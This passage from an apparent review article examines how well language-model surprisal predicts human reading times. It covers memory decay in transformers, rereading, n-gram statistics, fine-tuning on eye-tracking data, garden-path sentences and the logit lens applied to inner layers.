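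The Forgetting Transformer and stick-breaking attention looked more promising, and one or the other ranked first in five of the six settings. Both forget based on which words come in between, as well as how many there are. Psychologists have long argued that similar words interfere with each other in memory. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to find the subject of "ate" among three animals, although the sentence is only 11 words long. But the advantage over ALiBi was not statistically significant, so it is mainly a reason for further experiments.

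Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that forgetting can make a model's surprisal a worse predictor of reading times. They trained small transformers on 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years, and later on 100 million. Each earlier token's attention weight shrank with distance according to a fixed curve based on studies of human forgetting. When the decay began immediately, the models became worse at predicting text. When the last three to seven words stayed intact and decay began only after that, the models predicted text better than ordinary transformers and did better on a grammar test, but their surprisals predicted reading times worse on both Natural Stories and Dundee.

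This result was unexpected, because among models trained on so little text, better prediction usually means a better fit. Thamma and Heilbron checked whether the models had become too good at predicting rare words, which is the usual explanation for why larger models fit worse, but this did not account for the result. They also question whether ALiBi resembles human memory, since some of its heads retain words for much longer than working memory does. If they are right, the improvement Clark and colleagues found may have little to do with human-like forgetting.

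All the models trained with forgetting were small. Bu and colleagues' models fit human reading better as their perplexity fell (the correlation was −0.92), so they had not reached the point where further improvement makes the fit worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that shortening the context improved the fit of large English models most and did not improve that of the smallest. The small-model experiments therefore test whether forgetting makes a transformer more like a reader, but they cannot show whether it would reverse the decline in fit in a large one.

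### Reading the same text twice

Repeated reading gives the clearest example of a difference in short-term memory, because researchers know exactly what the reader has already seen. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking data from 360 people who read ten newspaper articles and then read two of them again. The surprisals came mainly from the 70-million-parameter Pythia, which had the best fit of 30 models.

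When the model received only the preceding words of the paragraph, as if it were new, its surprisals still predicted how long people spent on each word when rereading. The effect was weaker than on a first reading but still roughly linear. Gruteke Klein and colleagues then gave the model the complete paragraph before the second copy, to match what the readers had seen. Its surprisals fell almost to zero and in nearly all cases no longer improved predictions of reading times. Adding instructions like those the readers had received did not help, nor did using much larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

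The comparison is a little unfair to the readers, who had read at least three other paragraphs between the two readings, while the model in the main analysis received one copy directly after the other. A separate analysis that included the intervening paragraphs gave similar results for the tenth article, which people reread immediately after finishing it.

Researchers understand fairly well why surprisal collapses on repeated text. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the probability of whatever followed them, which lets a model copy a repeated passage almost perfectly. People who reread an article speed up, but they still slow down on words that would be improbable to a first-time reader.

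Ordinary texts rarely repeat whole paragraphs, so the experiment does not show how much copying contributes to the decline in fit. The experiment also raises a problem for surprisal theory, because a model with the same information as the reader should estimate the reader's expectations better, and here its estimates were useless. Models may remember the wrong things, but Gruteke Klein and colleagues also suggest that rereading times reflect more than processing difficulty. For example, a person may skim a passage because it no longer matters to them.

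### The n-gram hypothesis

In March 2026, Michaelov and Levy offered a different explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They propose that reading times on ordinary text mostly follow the statistics of very short word sequences. If so, a model's surprisals should predict reading times best when they resemble an n-gram model's, and less well as the model learns to use more of the context.

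They first counted word sequences in six text collections of up to trillions of tokens and correlated the resulting surprisals with reading times in the Provo corpus. Surprisals based on a word's own frequency or on one preceding word had the highest correlations, and each additional word of context weakened the correlation. Goodkind and Bicknell had found the opposite with 800 million words of news, where longer sequences gave better predictions. The size of the collections may explain part of the difference, since the correlations for sequences of three or more words tended to fall as the collections grew. For single words and pairs, more text made almost no difference or helped slightly.

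Michaelov and Levy followed ten Pythia models through training. The models' surprisals resembled two- and three-word statistics most closely after about 1,000 steps, the same point at which Oh and Schuler had found the best fit to reading times. After that, both the resemblance and the fit declined.

Finally, they added two other model families and the GECO corpus. For every saved copy of every model, they calculated how strongly its surprisals correlated with n-gram surprisals and with reading times. The table shows how closely these two correlations tracked each other for gaze duration, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

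| Model family | Provo: unigram | Provo: bigram | Provo: trigram | GECO: unigram | GECO: bigram | GECO: trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These correlations are high, but they do not show that n-gram statistics cause the good fit. Anything else that peaks at the same point in training, such as the specialisation of attention heads that other researchers have proposed, would produce a similar pattern. The analysis also used correlations with reading times that did not control for word length and frequency, so part of the match may come from frequency alone.

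Michaelov and Levy support their hypothesis with an argument about timing. The N400, which they take to reflect the activation of a word's meaning, occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a reader first sees the word. Fitting the word into the sentence takes longer. But readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to start preparing the next eye movement at least 110 milliseconds in advance. Michaelov and Levy estimate that a reader commits to leaving a word no later than about 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous word. The brain is still processing the previous word's meaning then, so the time spent on the current word can hardly depend on a complete understanding of the preceding text. An expectation based on word pairs requires only the identity of the previous word, which is available much sooner.

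Kajikawa and colleagues' results partly support this argument. The advantage of a very short context was especially clear for first fixations, the earliest eye-tracking measure they used, and absent in the Maze task, where people have to make sense of each word. But Michaelov and Levy tested only eye-tracking data. Fit also declines in self-paced reading, and the timing of eye movements cannot directly explain that decline because the task doesn't depend on them.

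### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts predict that surprisals based on less context will fit better, so the gains from shortened contexts do not help to choose between them. The accounts differ about the cause. In Oh and Linzen's account, readers would use the distant context if they could remember it. In Michaelov and Levy's, readers may remember it, but their eyes move on before it can have much influence.

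The two accounts also differ on how much a reader's knowledge should matter. If Oh and Linzen are right, expert and novice readers of the same text should need different models, as Škrjanec and Demberg found. The n-gram hypothesis could also accommodate this, because experts have seen different word pairs, but it gives no special role to facts. In the Presley example, the word before "Tupelo" is "of", which gives almost no information about the city, so bigram statistics would predict slow reading even for people who know the birthplace. The experiment Oh and Linzen propose, with a questionnaire about each fact, would test both accounts.

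Existing results fit neither account completely. Surprisal fits reading effort best when the model has 500 to 1,000 tokens of context, and hiding who is who makes the fit worse, so local word statistics cannot be the whole explanation. Michaelov and Levy accept this and say that their hypothesis leaves room for richer effects of context. The same results count against a memory account in which words simply fade with distance, since the useful information can be hundreds of words old. Readers may remember the people and events in a text in summary but lose its exact wording. A transformer keeps both, and no one has found a way to remove only the wording.

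The failure of fixed windows in Bu and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence against the n-gram hypothesis than it seems. Information can pass from word to word through successive layers, so the windows did not strictly limit how much context the models could use. The models were also small enough that anything that made them worse at predicting text probably worsened their fit to the reading data as well.

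### Fine-tuning on reading times

Researchers can also train a model to reduce the mismatch instead of looking for its cause. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) did this with three sizes of GPT-2 and gaze durations from Dundee, Provo and ZuCo, a corpus of people reading Wikipedia sentences and film reviews.

At each training step, they take a batch of words and find the linear regression that best predicts the reading times from the model's surprisals, word length and word frequency. They then adjust the model so that the remaining error shrinks:

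objective = −(average squared error of the best regression) − λ × (divergence from the original model)

The optional second term penalises the model for moving too far from its original predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method resembles tuning chatbots on human preferences, except that the training signal is how long people looked at words instead of which answers they liked.

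The table shows the increase in ΔLL on held-out words, without the penalty.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | Dundee | 43% | 33% | 55% |
| Provo | Dundee | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| ZuCo | Dundee | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Dundee | Provo | 18% | 5% | 31% |
| Provo | Provo | 25% | 16% | 45% |
| ZuCo | Provo | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Dundee | ZuCo | 25% | 12% | 37% |
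| Provo | ZuCo | 20% | 6% | 15% |
| ZuCo | ZuCo | 61% | 42% | 81% |

The largest gains mostly came from training and testing on the same corpus, but some of what the models learned carried over to other readers and texts. Training on about 1,100 words from Provo improved the fit to Dundee by 23 to 30 percent. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kiegeland and colleagues report the best result from any point in training, chosen using the test words.

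As the models' fit improved, their perplexity generally rose, their scores on a grammar test fell slightly, and the text they generated often became more repetitive. The penalty for moving away from the original model limited the rise in perplexity but also reduced the gains in fit. Earlier studies had changed a model's size or training and observed the effect on fit. This experiment changed the fit itself, and prediction still worsened as fit improved.

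The fine-tuned surprisals may not be better estimates of what readers expect. During training, the regressions tended to give more weight to surprisal and less to word length. This could happen if the model assigned higher surprisals to long words, whether or not readers find them unexpected. Its surprisals would then predict reading times better partly because they included an effect of word length, which would make them less useful for testing surprisal theory.

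## Sentences that mislead the reader

Most of the reading times so far come from stories, news and encyclopedia articles, which contain few difficult sentences. A model could fit these times well and still fail on sentences that make people stop and start again. Psycholinguists therefore also test surprisal on garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests a structure that a later word shows to be wrong. Surprisal severely underestimates how long people take to read these sentences, and researchers disagree about whether the models' probabilities cause the error.

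### "The old man the boat"

In "The old man the boat", "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning to crew. Most readers first take "the old man" to mean one elderly man, so they expect a verb next and find "the" instead. The surprisals in this table are invented.

| Word | Likely interpretation at that point | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | A noun is coming | 3 |
| old | "Old" describes that noun | 9 |
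| man | The sentence is about an old man | 3 |
| the | There should have been a verb here | 9 |
| boat | Perhaps "man" was the verb | 8 |

People slow down most at the word that reveals the mistake and at the words right after it. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* treats the second "the" as the revealing word. The sentence could still continue "The old man the boat rescued was grateful", but few readers will expect that either.

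Surprisal theory can explain the slowdown without any special process for correcting mistakes. Suppose that after "The old man", a reader gives a probability of 0.998 to "man" being a noun and 0.002 to its being a verb. Suppose also that "the" has a probability of 0.001 after the noun and 0.4 after the verb. Then:

P(the) = 0.998 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0018

In "The old man the boat", the second "the" has a surprisal of 9.1 bits and raises the probability that "man" is a verb from 0.2 percent to about 44 percent. In "The sailors man the boat", where "man" is clearly a verb, the same word would have only 1.3 bits. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the difference predicts 31 milliseconds of extra reading time. But "old" also has about 9 bits, so surprisal predicts a similar delay there, even though hardly anyone stumbles over "old".

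Theories of this kind are called one-stage theories because a single process handles both easy and misleading sentences. In two-stage theories, readers keep only one or a few interpretations in mind. When none fits the next word, readers have to build one they had dropped or never considered. This step, called reanalysis, takes extra time. A one-stage theory is simpler, since predictability affects reading anyway, but it has to predict the full size of the slowdown.

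### Predicting the slowdown

In surprisal theory, a bit adds the same amount of time in every sentence. Researchers can therefore estimate the rate on ordinary sentences and apply it to misleading ones:

predicted slowdown = milliseconds per bit × (surprisal in the garden-path sentence − surprisal in the control)

The control is a nearly identical sentence without the misleading opening. The calculations also include the surprisals of the preceding words, because of spillover.

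*Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021) shows how large a difference in surprisal would be needed to explain the slowdown in garden-path sentences. An earlier experiment had found a slowdown of 70 milliseconds for one type of garden-path sentence. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the word that reveals the correct structure would need 17.5 more bits of surprisal than in the control sentence, so it would have to be about 185,000 times less probable.

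They tested three types of sentence using existing self-paced reading times, from 224 people for two of the types and from 73 for the third. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) then tested the same types on 2,000 people in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. The table shows one of their examples of each type. In all three, the word "remained" shows readers that they have misread the sentence.

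| Garden-path sentence | Control | Observed slowdown, van Schijndel and Linzen (ms) | Observed slowdown, Huang and colleagues (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was fed" | 22 | 202 |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | comma after "attacked" | 28 | 150 |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "found that" | 15 | 64 |

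The first sentence is about a girl who was fed lamb. The 2021 figures are averages over the revealing word and the next two, while the 2024 figures are for the word right after the revealing one, where the slowdown was largest. Huang and colleagues also showed each person only four sentences of each type, which gave people little chance to get used to them.

Van Schijndel and Linzen computed surprisal with two recurrent networks. One was trained on Wikipedia, where sentences average 27 words. The other was trained on soap-opera dialogue, where they average nine, in case Wikipedia's long sentences had made complicated structures too predictable for the first network. For both networks, each bit of surprisal corresponded to about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time. Both predicted some slowdown for every type of sentence, but far less than readers showed.

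The networks also predicted a slightly larger slowdown for the "found" type than for the "attacked" type, the reverse of what readers showed. A higher rate per bit would make all the predictions larger but would not correct their order. Two further checks ruled out simple failures of the networks. The networks did give some words low enough probabilities elsewhere, and their predictions reflected the structure of the ambiguous sentences.

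The shortfall was even larger in the 2024 data. For the "fed" sentences, GPT-2 and the Wikipedia network each predicted a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds, roughly a thirtieth of the observed 202. For the "found" sentences, the observed slowdown was ten times the prediction. Both models predicted similar slowdowns for all three types, although the "fed" sentences slowed readers three times as much as the "found" ones.

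Many readers never worked out what the sentences meant. After some of the "fed" sentences, Huang and colleagues asked questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", and only 44 percent of the answers were right, compared with 37 percent for the "attacked" sentences. So the extra time can't simply be the time it takes to find the correct interpretation, because many people took that extra time and still got the sentence wrong.

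### Moving forward and looking back

In self-paced reading, earlier words disappear from the screen, so a confused reader can only wait before pressing the key. The measured time may include both recognising the word and trying to repair the sentence. To separate the two, Timkey, Huang and colleagues tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read the same sentences displayed in full (*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, 2026).

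They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models including GPT-2, eight sizes of Pythia at 19 points in training, recurrent networks, models with explicit grammars and models that randomly forget earlier words. As before, they estimated the rate per bit from ordinary sentences, but this time separately for each eye-movement measure.

The researchers also divided the readings by whether the eyes moved forward or back after first leaving a word. They recorded the time spent on the word in both cases and, when the eyes moved back, also the go-past duration, which includes any rereading. The table shows how much each measure increased in garden-path sentences compared with controls, averaged over the three types. The predictions are the largest from the best-fitting model of each kind.

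| Measure | Revealing word, observed | Revealing word, predicted | Next word, observed | Next word, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, if the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes moved back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past duration, if the eyes moved back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted most of the slowdown when people kept reading without looking back, but a tenth or less of the extra time when they did look back. It also greatly underestimated how often they looked back.

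Timkey and colleagues describe this as a difference between early and late effects, but one result doesn't fit. Before looking back, readers had already spent 51 milliseconds longer on the word than in the control sentences, while the largest predicted delay was 6 milliseconds. This delay occurs as early as the one that surprisal predicts well. The two differ in whether the reader then looks back, and the difficulty seems to start before the eyes move.

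The good match for forward reading is also less exact than it looks. The observed effect was 17 milliseconds, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27. For the "fed" sentences, the slowdown on the next word was 33 milliseconds, three times GPT-2's prediction.

A curved relation between surprisal and effort would not correct the predictions for rereading. Timkey and colleagues compared garden-path words with words in ordinary sentences that had the same GPT-2 surprisal. For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, when readers looked back, the go-past duration on the following word averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. A formula based on surprisal alone would predict about the same time for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

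The rate per bit is also unlikely to be far too low. Even at an optimistic 12.4 milliseconds per bit, surprisal would have to differ by about 34 bits between a garden-path sentence and its control to account for the low end of the rereading effect. The model that gave this rate assigned no word in the experimental sentences a surprisal above 25 bits.

Models with more parameters and more training text did worse, consistently predicting smaller garden-path effects. They also fit reading times on ordinary text less well. Taking surprisals from a model's inner layers might improve the predictions for forward reading, but Timkey and colleagues do not expect it to close the gap for rereading.

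### How many interpretations people keep open

One defense of surprisal theory is that models consider more interpretations at once than people do. If a reader has dropped the correct interpretation of a sentence, the word that reveals it should be much more surprising to that reader than to a model that still gives that interpretation some probability. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested this explanation.

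GPT-2 has no explicit list of interpretations that researchers could shorten. They therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict each word together with the structure of the sentence. After every word, the program keeps the *k* most probable structures, or parses, and uses only those to predict the next word:

P(next word) = Σ P(parse) × P(next word | parse), summed over the *k* parses it has kept

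They trained 20 such models on 42 or 100 million words and varied *k* from 1 to 1,000. In a more extreme version, they started with 1,000 parses of each garden-path sentence and removed every parse with the correct interpretation, which forced the model to make the same mistake as the reader.

Keeping fewer parses did increase the predicted slowdown, which was largest with between two and ten parses. With only one, the parses were so poor that the revealing word became nearly as improbable in the control sentences as in the misleading ones, so the predicted slowdown shrank. But even the largest predictions were far below the observed slowdowns, and so were those from the models that could not consider the correct interpretation at all.

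In the boat example, if the reader stops considering "man" as a verb, the probability of "the" falls from 0.0018 to 0.001. Its surprisal rises from 9.1 to 10 bits, which adds less than 4 milliseconds. In the experiment's sentences, the revealing word is ungrammatical under the wrong interpretation, so its surprisal should rise much more. But the models gave that word far too high a probability for surprisal to account for slowdowns of up to 202 milliseconds.

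A small fixed limit on the number of parses also fits ordinary reading badly. On the ordinary sentences from the same experiment, surprisals computed from more parses predicted reading times better, with little improvement beyond about 25. If people always kept only a few interpretations open, the same small number should have worked best for both kinds of sentence.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that models' surprisals are too low because models keep more interpretations open than people do. It does not rule out that people keep only a few open, since in a two-stage theory they might do so and spend the extra time repairing a wrong interpretation.

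### Nested clauses and agreement errors

Surprisal also underestimates difficulty in sentences where the reader has no wrong interpretation to abandon, or no right one to find.

"The bus driver who the kids followed" is harder to read than "the bus driver who followed the kids". Surprisal theory predicts a delay at the second "the", because a verb is more likely after "who". Memory-based theories predict the delay at "followed", where the reader must connect the verb with a driver mentioned several words earlier. The self-paced reading data showed a delay only at the verb, though Huang and colleagues warn that this delay could be spillover from "the kids".

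In the eye-tracking data, the predictions were again close for one measure and much too low for another. When readers kept going, they spent 17 milliseconds longer on "the", and GPT-2 predicted 14. But they looked back from "kids" 154 percent more often than in the easier version, while the largest predicted increase was 24 percent.

Nesting one such clause inside another, as in the earlier sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog, strains memory even more. One response is to compute surprisal from an imperfect memory of the context, and Hahn and colleagues built a working model of this idea in 2022. That may help with nested clauses, but Huang and colleagues expect it to make garden-path predictions even worse. A reader who is unsure of the exact wording can imagine a comma after "attacked", which makes "remained" unsurprising. In the eye-tracking study, the models that forget words did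 not predict rereading noticeably better than the others.

Agreement errors are a useful comparison because readers can't repair them by finding another structure. In "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately", no interpretation makes "stops" grammatical. People still took 57 milliseconds longer to read the following word than in the correct version, about seven times the slowdown the models predicted.

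This is hard to explain if reanalysis accounts for the entire shortfall. Noticing an error may itself slow readers down, or the rate per bit may be too low for almost impossible words. However, readers recovered faster from these errors than from the "fed" and "attacked" sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may have attributed the error to a typo or a lapse of memory and moved on.

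### Wrong probabilities or a separate repair process

The shortfall arises either because people's expectations differ from the models' probabilities or because reanalysis takes time that no word probability can capture. Both explanations have some support.

If the probabilities are at fault, people may give grammar more weight in their predictions than the models give it. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen tested this in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) by weighting the predictability of a word's grammatical role separately from the predictability of the word itself. The predicted slowdowns grew but were still much too small.

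*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* provides the best evidence that the models' probabilities are wrong. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on reading times from the 2024 garden-path data, using the method that Kiegeland and colleagues had applied to ordinary text. It then tested the model on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the critical point. For the word after the revealing one, the table shows how much of the observed slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted.

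| Sentence type | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "fed" | 7% | 73% |
| "attacked" | 15% | 73% |
| "found" | 19% | 83% |

The fine-tuned model also ranked the three types correctly and predicted reading times on ordinary text better than before. Training on one type helped with the others. After training only on "fed" sentences, the model predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for "found" sentences, up from 9.6. But its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80.

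Fine-tuning might be able to fit any pattern of reading times, whether or not prediction causes it. To check this, the study fine-tuned GPT-2 to reproduce the extra difficulty of "followed" in "who the kids followed", which most researchers attribute to memory. The best model learned only 22 percent of the effect, and the training usually made predictions for ordinary text worse. Fine-tuning therefore cannot fit every pattern, but as with Kiegeland and colleagues' models, the new surprisals may still reflect causes of slow reading other than prediction.

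The study concludes that some set of probabilities can reproduce most of the slowdown, which earlier failures had made seem unlikely, but that this does not rule out reanalysis. It also notes that researchers who can freely choose the training procedure might always find probabilities that fit, a problem like the one behind Cotterell's charge of tautology. It proposes restricting the training, for instance to the amount of text that a person might encounter, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing structures.

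The eye-tracking data are harder to explain with better probabilities, and the fine-tuned model has not been tested on them. It was trained on self-paced reading times, which don't separate the cases where people would have continued from those where they would have looked back. The difference in surprisal would need to be about ten times as large to predict the 313 milliseconds of extra go-past time. That would also raise the predicted delay for forward reading from 12 to about 120 milliseconds, while the actual delay was 17 milliseconds.

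Surprisal theory could explain why only some readers stumbled if people's expectations vary from one reading to the next. Those who looked back may not have had the right interpretation in mind, unlike those who kept going. But the models that were forced to make the same mistake still predicted far too little delay, so this explanation would also require much lower probabilities than any of those models produced.

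On balance, the evidence suggests that readers detect and repair errors in addition to predicting. Garden-path sentences are therefore weaker evidence of a mismatch between models and people than the size of the shortfall suggests. If much of the extra time goes into repair, a model could have the same expectations as a reader and still fail to predict that time. The forward reading times suggest that the models' expectations about these sentences are roughly right.

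It is less clear what determines how much effort the repair takes. *Syntactic Belief Update* measures how much each word changes the probabilities of the possible sentence structures, regardless of which words fill them. "The dog chased the table" and "The dog chased the cat" are almost equally easy by this measure, although "table" is much more surprising. The measure ranked the three types of garden-path sentence correctly, which ordinary surprisal did not. It still predicted too small a slowdown, and it did not explain why some sentences of the same type are harder than others.

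A complete two-stage theory would have to predict when repair begins and how long it takes. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen suggest that a sudden jump in surprisal could signal that repair has begun. Language models would then still help predict where readers have difficulty, but a separate model would have to predict how long they take to recover.

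## Predictions from inner layers and signals from the brain

A transformer builds its prediction gradually as its internal states pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all the surprisals discussed so far came from the last layer, including those whose fit to reading times declines as models grow. If an earlier layer matches readers better, a large model may form expectations fairly close to human ones that are lost as later layers refine the prediction.

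### The logit lens

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist described a way to get a prediction from any layer. A transformer ends with an output step that turns the last layer's state into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer and skips the layers in between:

P(next token, layer *l*) = softmax(LayerNorm(h) × W)

Here h is the state at layer *l* for the most recent token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. LayerNorm rescales the list. W is a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the rescaled list by W gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Surprisals are computed from these probabilities in the usual way.

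One pass through a text therefore produces a separate set of surprisals for each layer, or 48 sets for the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. In an invented example, "Presley" after "Elvis" might have a surprisal of 6 bits at layer 10 (a probability of 1/64) and almost 0 bits at the last layer.

The output step was trained to decode only the last layer, so it may decode earlier ones inaccurately. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this with an extra linear transformation at each layer, trained to bring the result close to the model's final prediction. The training uses ordinary text and no reading times. Riccio and Maturo report in *The Depth of a Prediction* that the developers of the tuned lens now describe the versions they released as severely undertrained.

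### Early layers for reading, late layers for the Maze task

In 2025, Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. Their 15 datasets covered self-paced reading, gaze durations, the Maze task and the N400. For some of these datasets, the table shows the average ΔLL from the current word's surprisal, multiplied by 1,000, for each fifth of a model's layers.

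| Text | Measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| Dundee | Gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| ZuCo | Gaze duration | 34.8 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| ZuCo | N400 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
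| Filler sentences | Self-paced reading | 7.4 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Filler sentences | Gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Filler sentences | Maze | 4.7 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 35.9 | 83.2 |

The contrast is clearest in Natural Stories because people read the same texts in both self-paced reading and Maze. Early layers predict self-paced reading more than three times as well as late layers, while late layers predict Maze responses about twenty times as well as early ones. The tuned lens shows the same pattern. From early to late layers, its predictive power falls from 17 to 6 for self-paced reading and rises from 10 to 40 for Maze.

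Kuribayashi and colleagues relate this to timing. The eyes usually leave a word after about 200 milliseconds, before the N400 peaks, and a Maze response requires deciding whether a word fits the sentence. On their account, early layers resemble the quick, shallow part of reading and later layers the slower part.

Early layers also use context less. Their surprisals resemble bigram surprisals, and the resemblance weakens steadily with depth. Using the best inner layer instead of the last one reduced errors most on long and rare words, where large models' final surprisals tend to be too low. Both findings fit Michaelov and Levy's proposal that eye movements mostly follow very local word statistics.

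The link between depth and speed has exceptions. In the UCL corpus, the earliest layers predicted total reading time, which includes any later return to a word, by far the best. ΔLL fell from 212 in the first fifth of layers to 3 in the last. For the N400 in the same corpus, the first fifth gave the best fit under the logit lens, but the last fifth did under the tuned lens. Kuribayashi and colleagues accept that the pattern seems to hold mainly for the four standard measures.

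### Whether larger models contain better layers

Kuribayashi and colleagues also compared the best layers of different models. On average across the datasets, the best layer's fit improved with model size, whereas fit usually declines with size. They conclude that large models contain smaller, more human-like ones. On the Maze data from Natural Stories, however, larger models fit worse even at their best layer.

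This comparison may favour deep models. The smallest Pythia has 6 layers and the largest OPT has 64, and the highest of 64 noisy scores will tend to exceed the highest of 6 even if the layers are equally good. Riccio and Maturo point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues also used the same data to choose the best layer and to score it.

Kuribayashi and colleagues addressed part of this objection by counting the layers that fit reading times better than any final layer in the same model family. Between 73 and 94 percent of the layers in GPT-2 XL and the larger OPT models did, which is too many to attribute to a few lucky layers. The result was weaker for Pythia, where no layer of the one-billion-parameter model passed this test on Dundee, and often weaker with the tuned lens. The test also compares a large model's inner layers with a small model's final layer, although the small model has inner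 layers too.

Averaging over all layers is fairer because it doesn't reward a model for having more of them. A regression in the same paper's appendix does this, pooling all the datasets. The largest Pythia's average ΔLL was 0.0038 higher than that of the 160-million-parameter one, and GPT-2 XL's was 0.0013 higher than the smallest GPT-2's. The largest and smallest OPT models differed by only 0.0004. Larger models therefore seem to do slightly better even without the advantage of having more layers to choose from, but the pooled data include the N400 and Maze, which may behave differently from ordinary reading.

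Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, tested inner layers on texts not used to choose them. They used 12 newer models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The readers came from many countries and read 12 short encyclopedia texts in English, their second language. For each text, Hayakawa and Saggion picked the layer that did best on the other 11 and used it to predict gaze durations on that text, separately for readers with large and small English vocabularies.

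The chosen layer had a smaller error than the final layer in 21 of 24 comparisons, so the advantage of inner layers is real, but it is small. In the most favourable case, the average error in the logarithm of gaze duration fell from 0.0889 to 0.0867, compared with 0.0896 for a regression without surprisal. Larger models did not consistently have smaller errors. With the chosen layers, the larger Llama did better than the smaller one, the three Gemma models were nearly equal, and the largest OLMo did worse than the smallest. Final layers didn't get consistently worse with size either, although the comparison included no model small enough to be at the start of the decline.

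In a passage about sleep, the larger Llama's final layer gave the "and" in "improves concentration and mental alertness" a surprisal of 1.7, but the chosen inner layer gave it 9.5. No reader would be that surprised by "and". A layer can therefore predict reading times slightly better overall without giving believable estimates of what readers expect.

Riccio and Maturo tried to use the whole sequence of layers instead of choosing one. For each word, they calculated the average depth at which its surprisal changes:

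resolution depth = Σ (depth × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

A word whose surprisal drops in the first few layers and then stays level has a low value. Across ten models and eight corpora of English reading data, people spent longer on words with higher values, even when the final surprisals were equal. The improvement on held-out data was only 0.00026 nats per word, about 2 percent of what surprisal contributed. It varied by corpus, and GPT-2's gain came almost entirely from one. The result suggests that no single layer contains all the information about reading time in a model's predictions, but the missing part seems small.

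### Inner layers and misleading sentences

Early layers could not be a general model of human reading if they failed on difficult sentences. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 19 models and self-paced reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected for 120 sentence pairs, each with a harder and an easier version. The researchers predicted the slowdown in the harder versions much as earlier studies had, but used each layer's surprisals separately.

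Early layers predicted almost no slowdown because they mainly use the last few words. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", the words "the lamb remained" look normal on their own. Later layers predicted larger slowdowns because they take more of the sentence into account. But every layer of every model still underestimated the observed slowdowns for garden-path sentences, and the tuned lens did not help.

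In a second test, they calculated ΔLL separately for the words around the difficult point and for the rest of each sentence. In the largest Pythia model, deeper layers fit better around the difficult point of the "fed" sentences (a correlation of 0.88 between depth and fit) but worse at the same point in the easier versions (−0.83). Most other models showed a similar contrast, with some exceptions among the OPT models.

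Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people normally read with shallow predictions and switch to deeper processing when a sentence becomes difficult. If so, a large disagreement between a model's first and last layers might mark where readers need to switch. The researchers calculated how much a word's surprisal changes from the first layer to the last, along with two measures of how much the whole distribution of predictions changes. These measures often improved the regressions, but the slowdowns they predicted were under 10 milliseconds.

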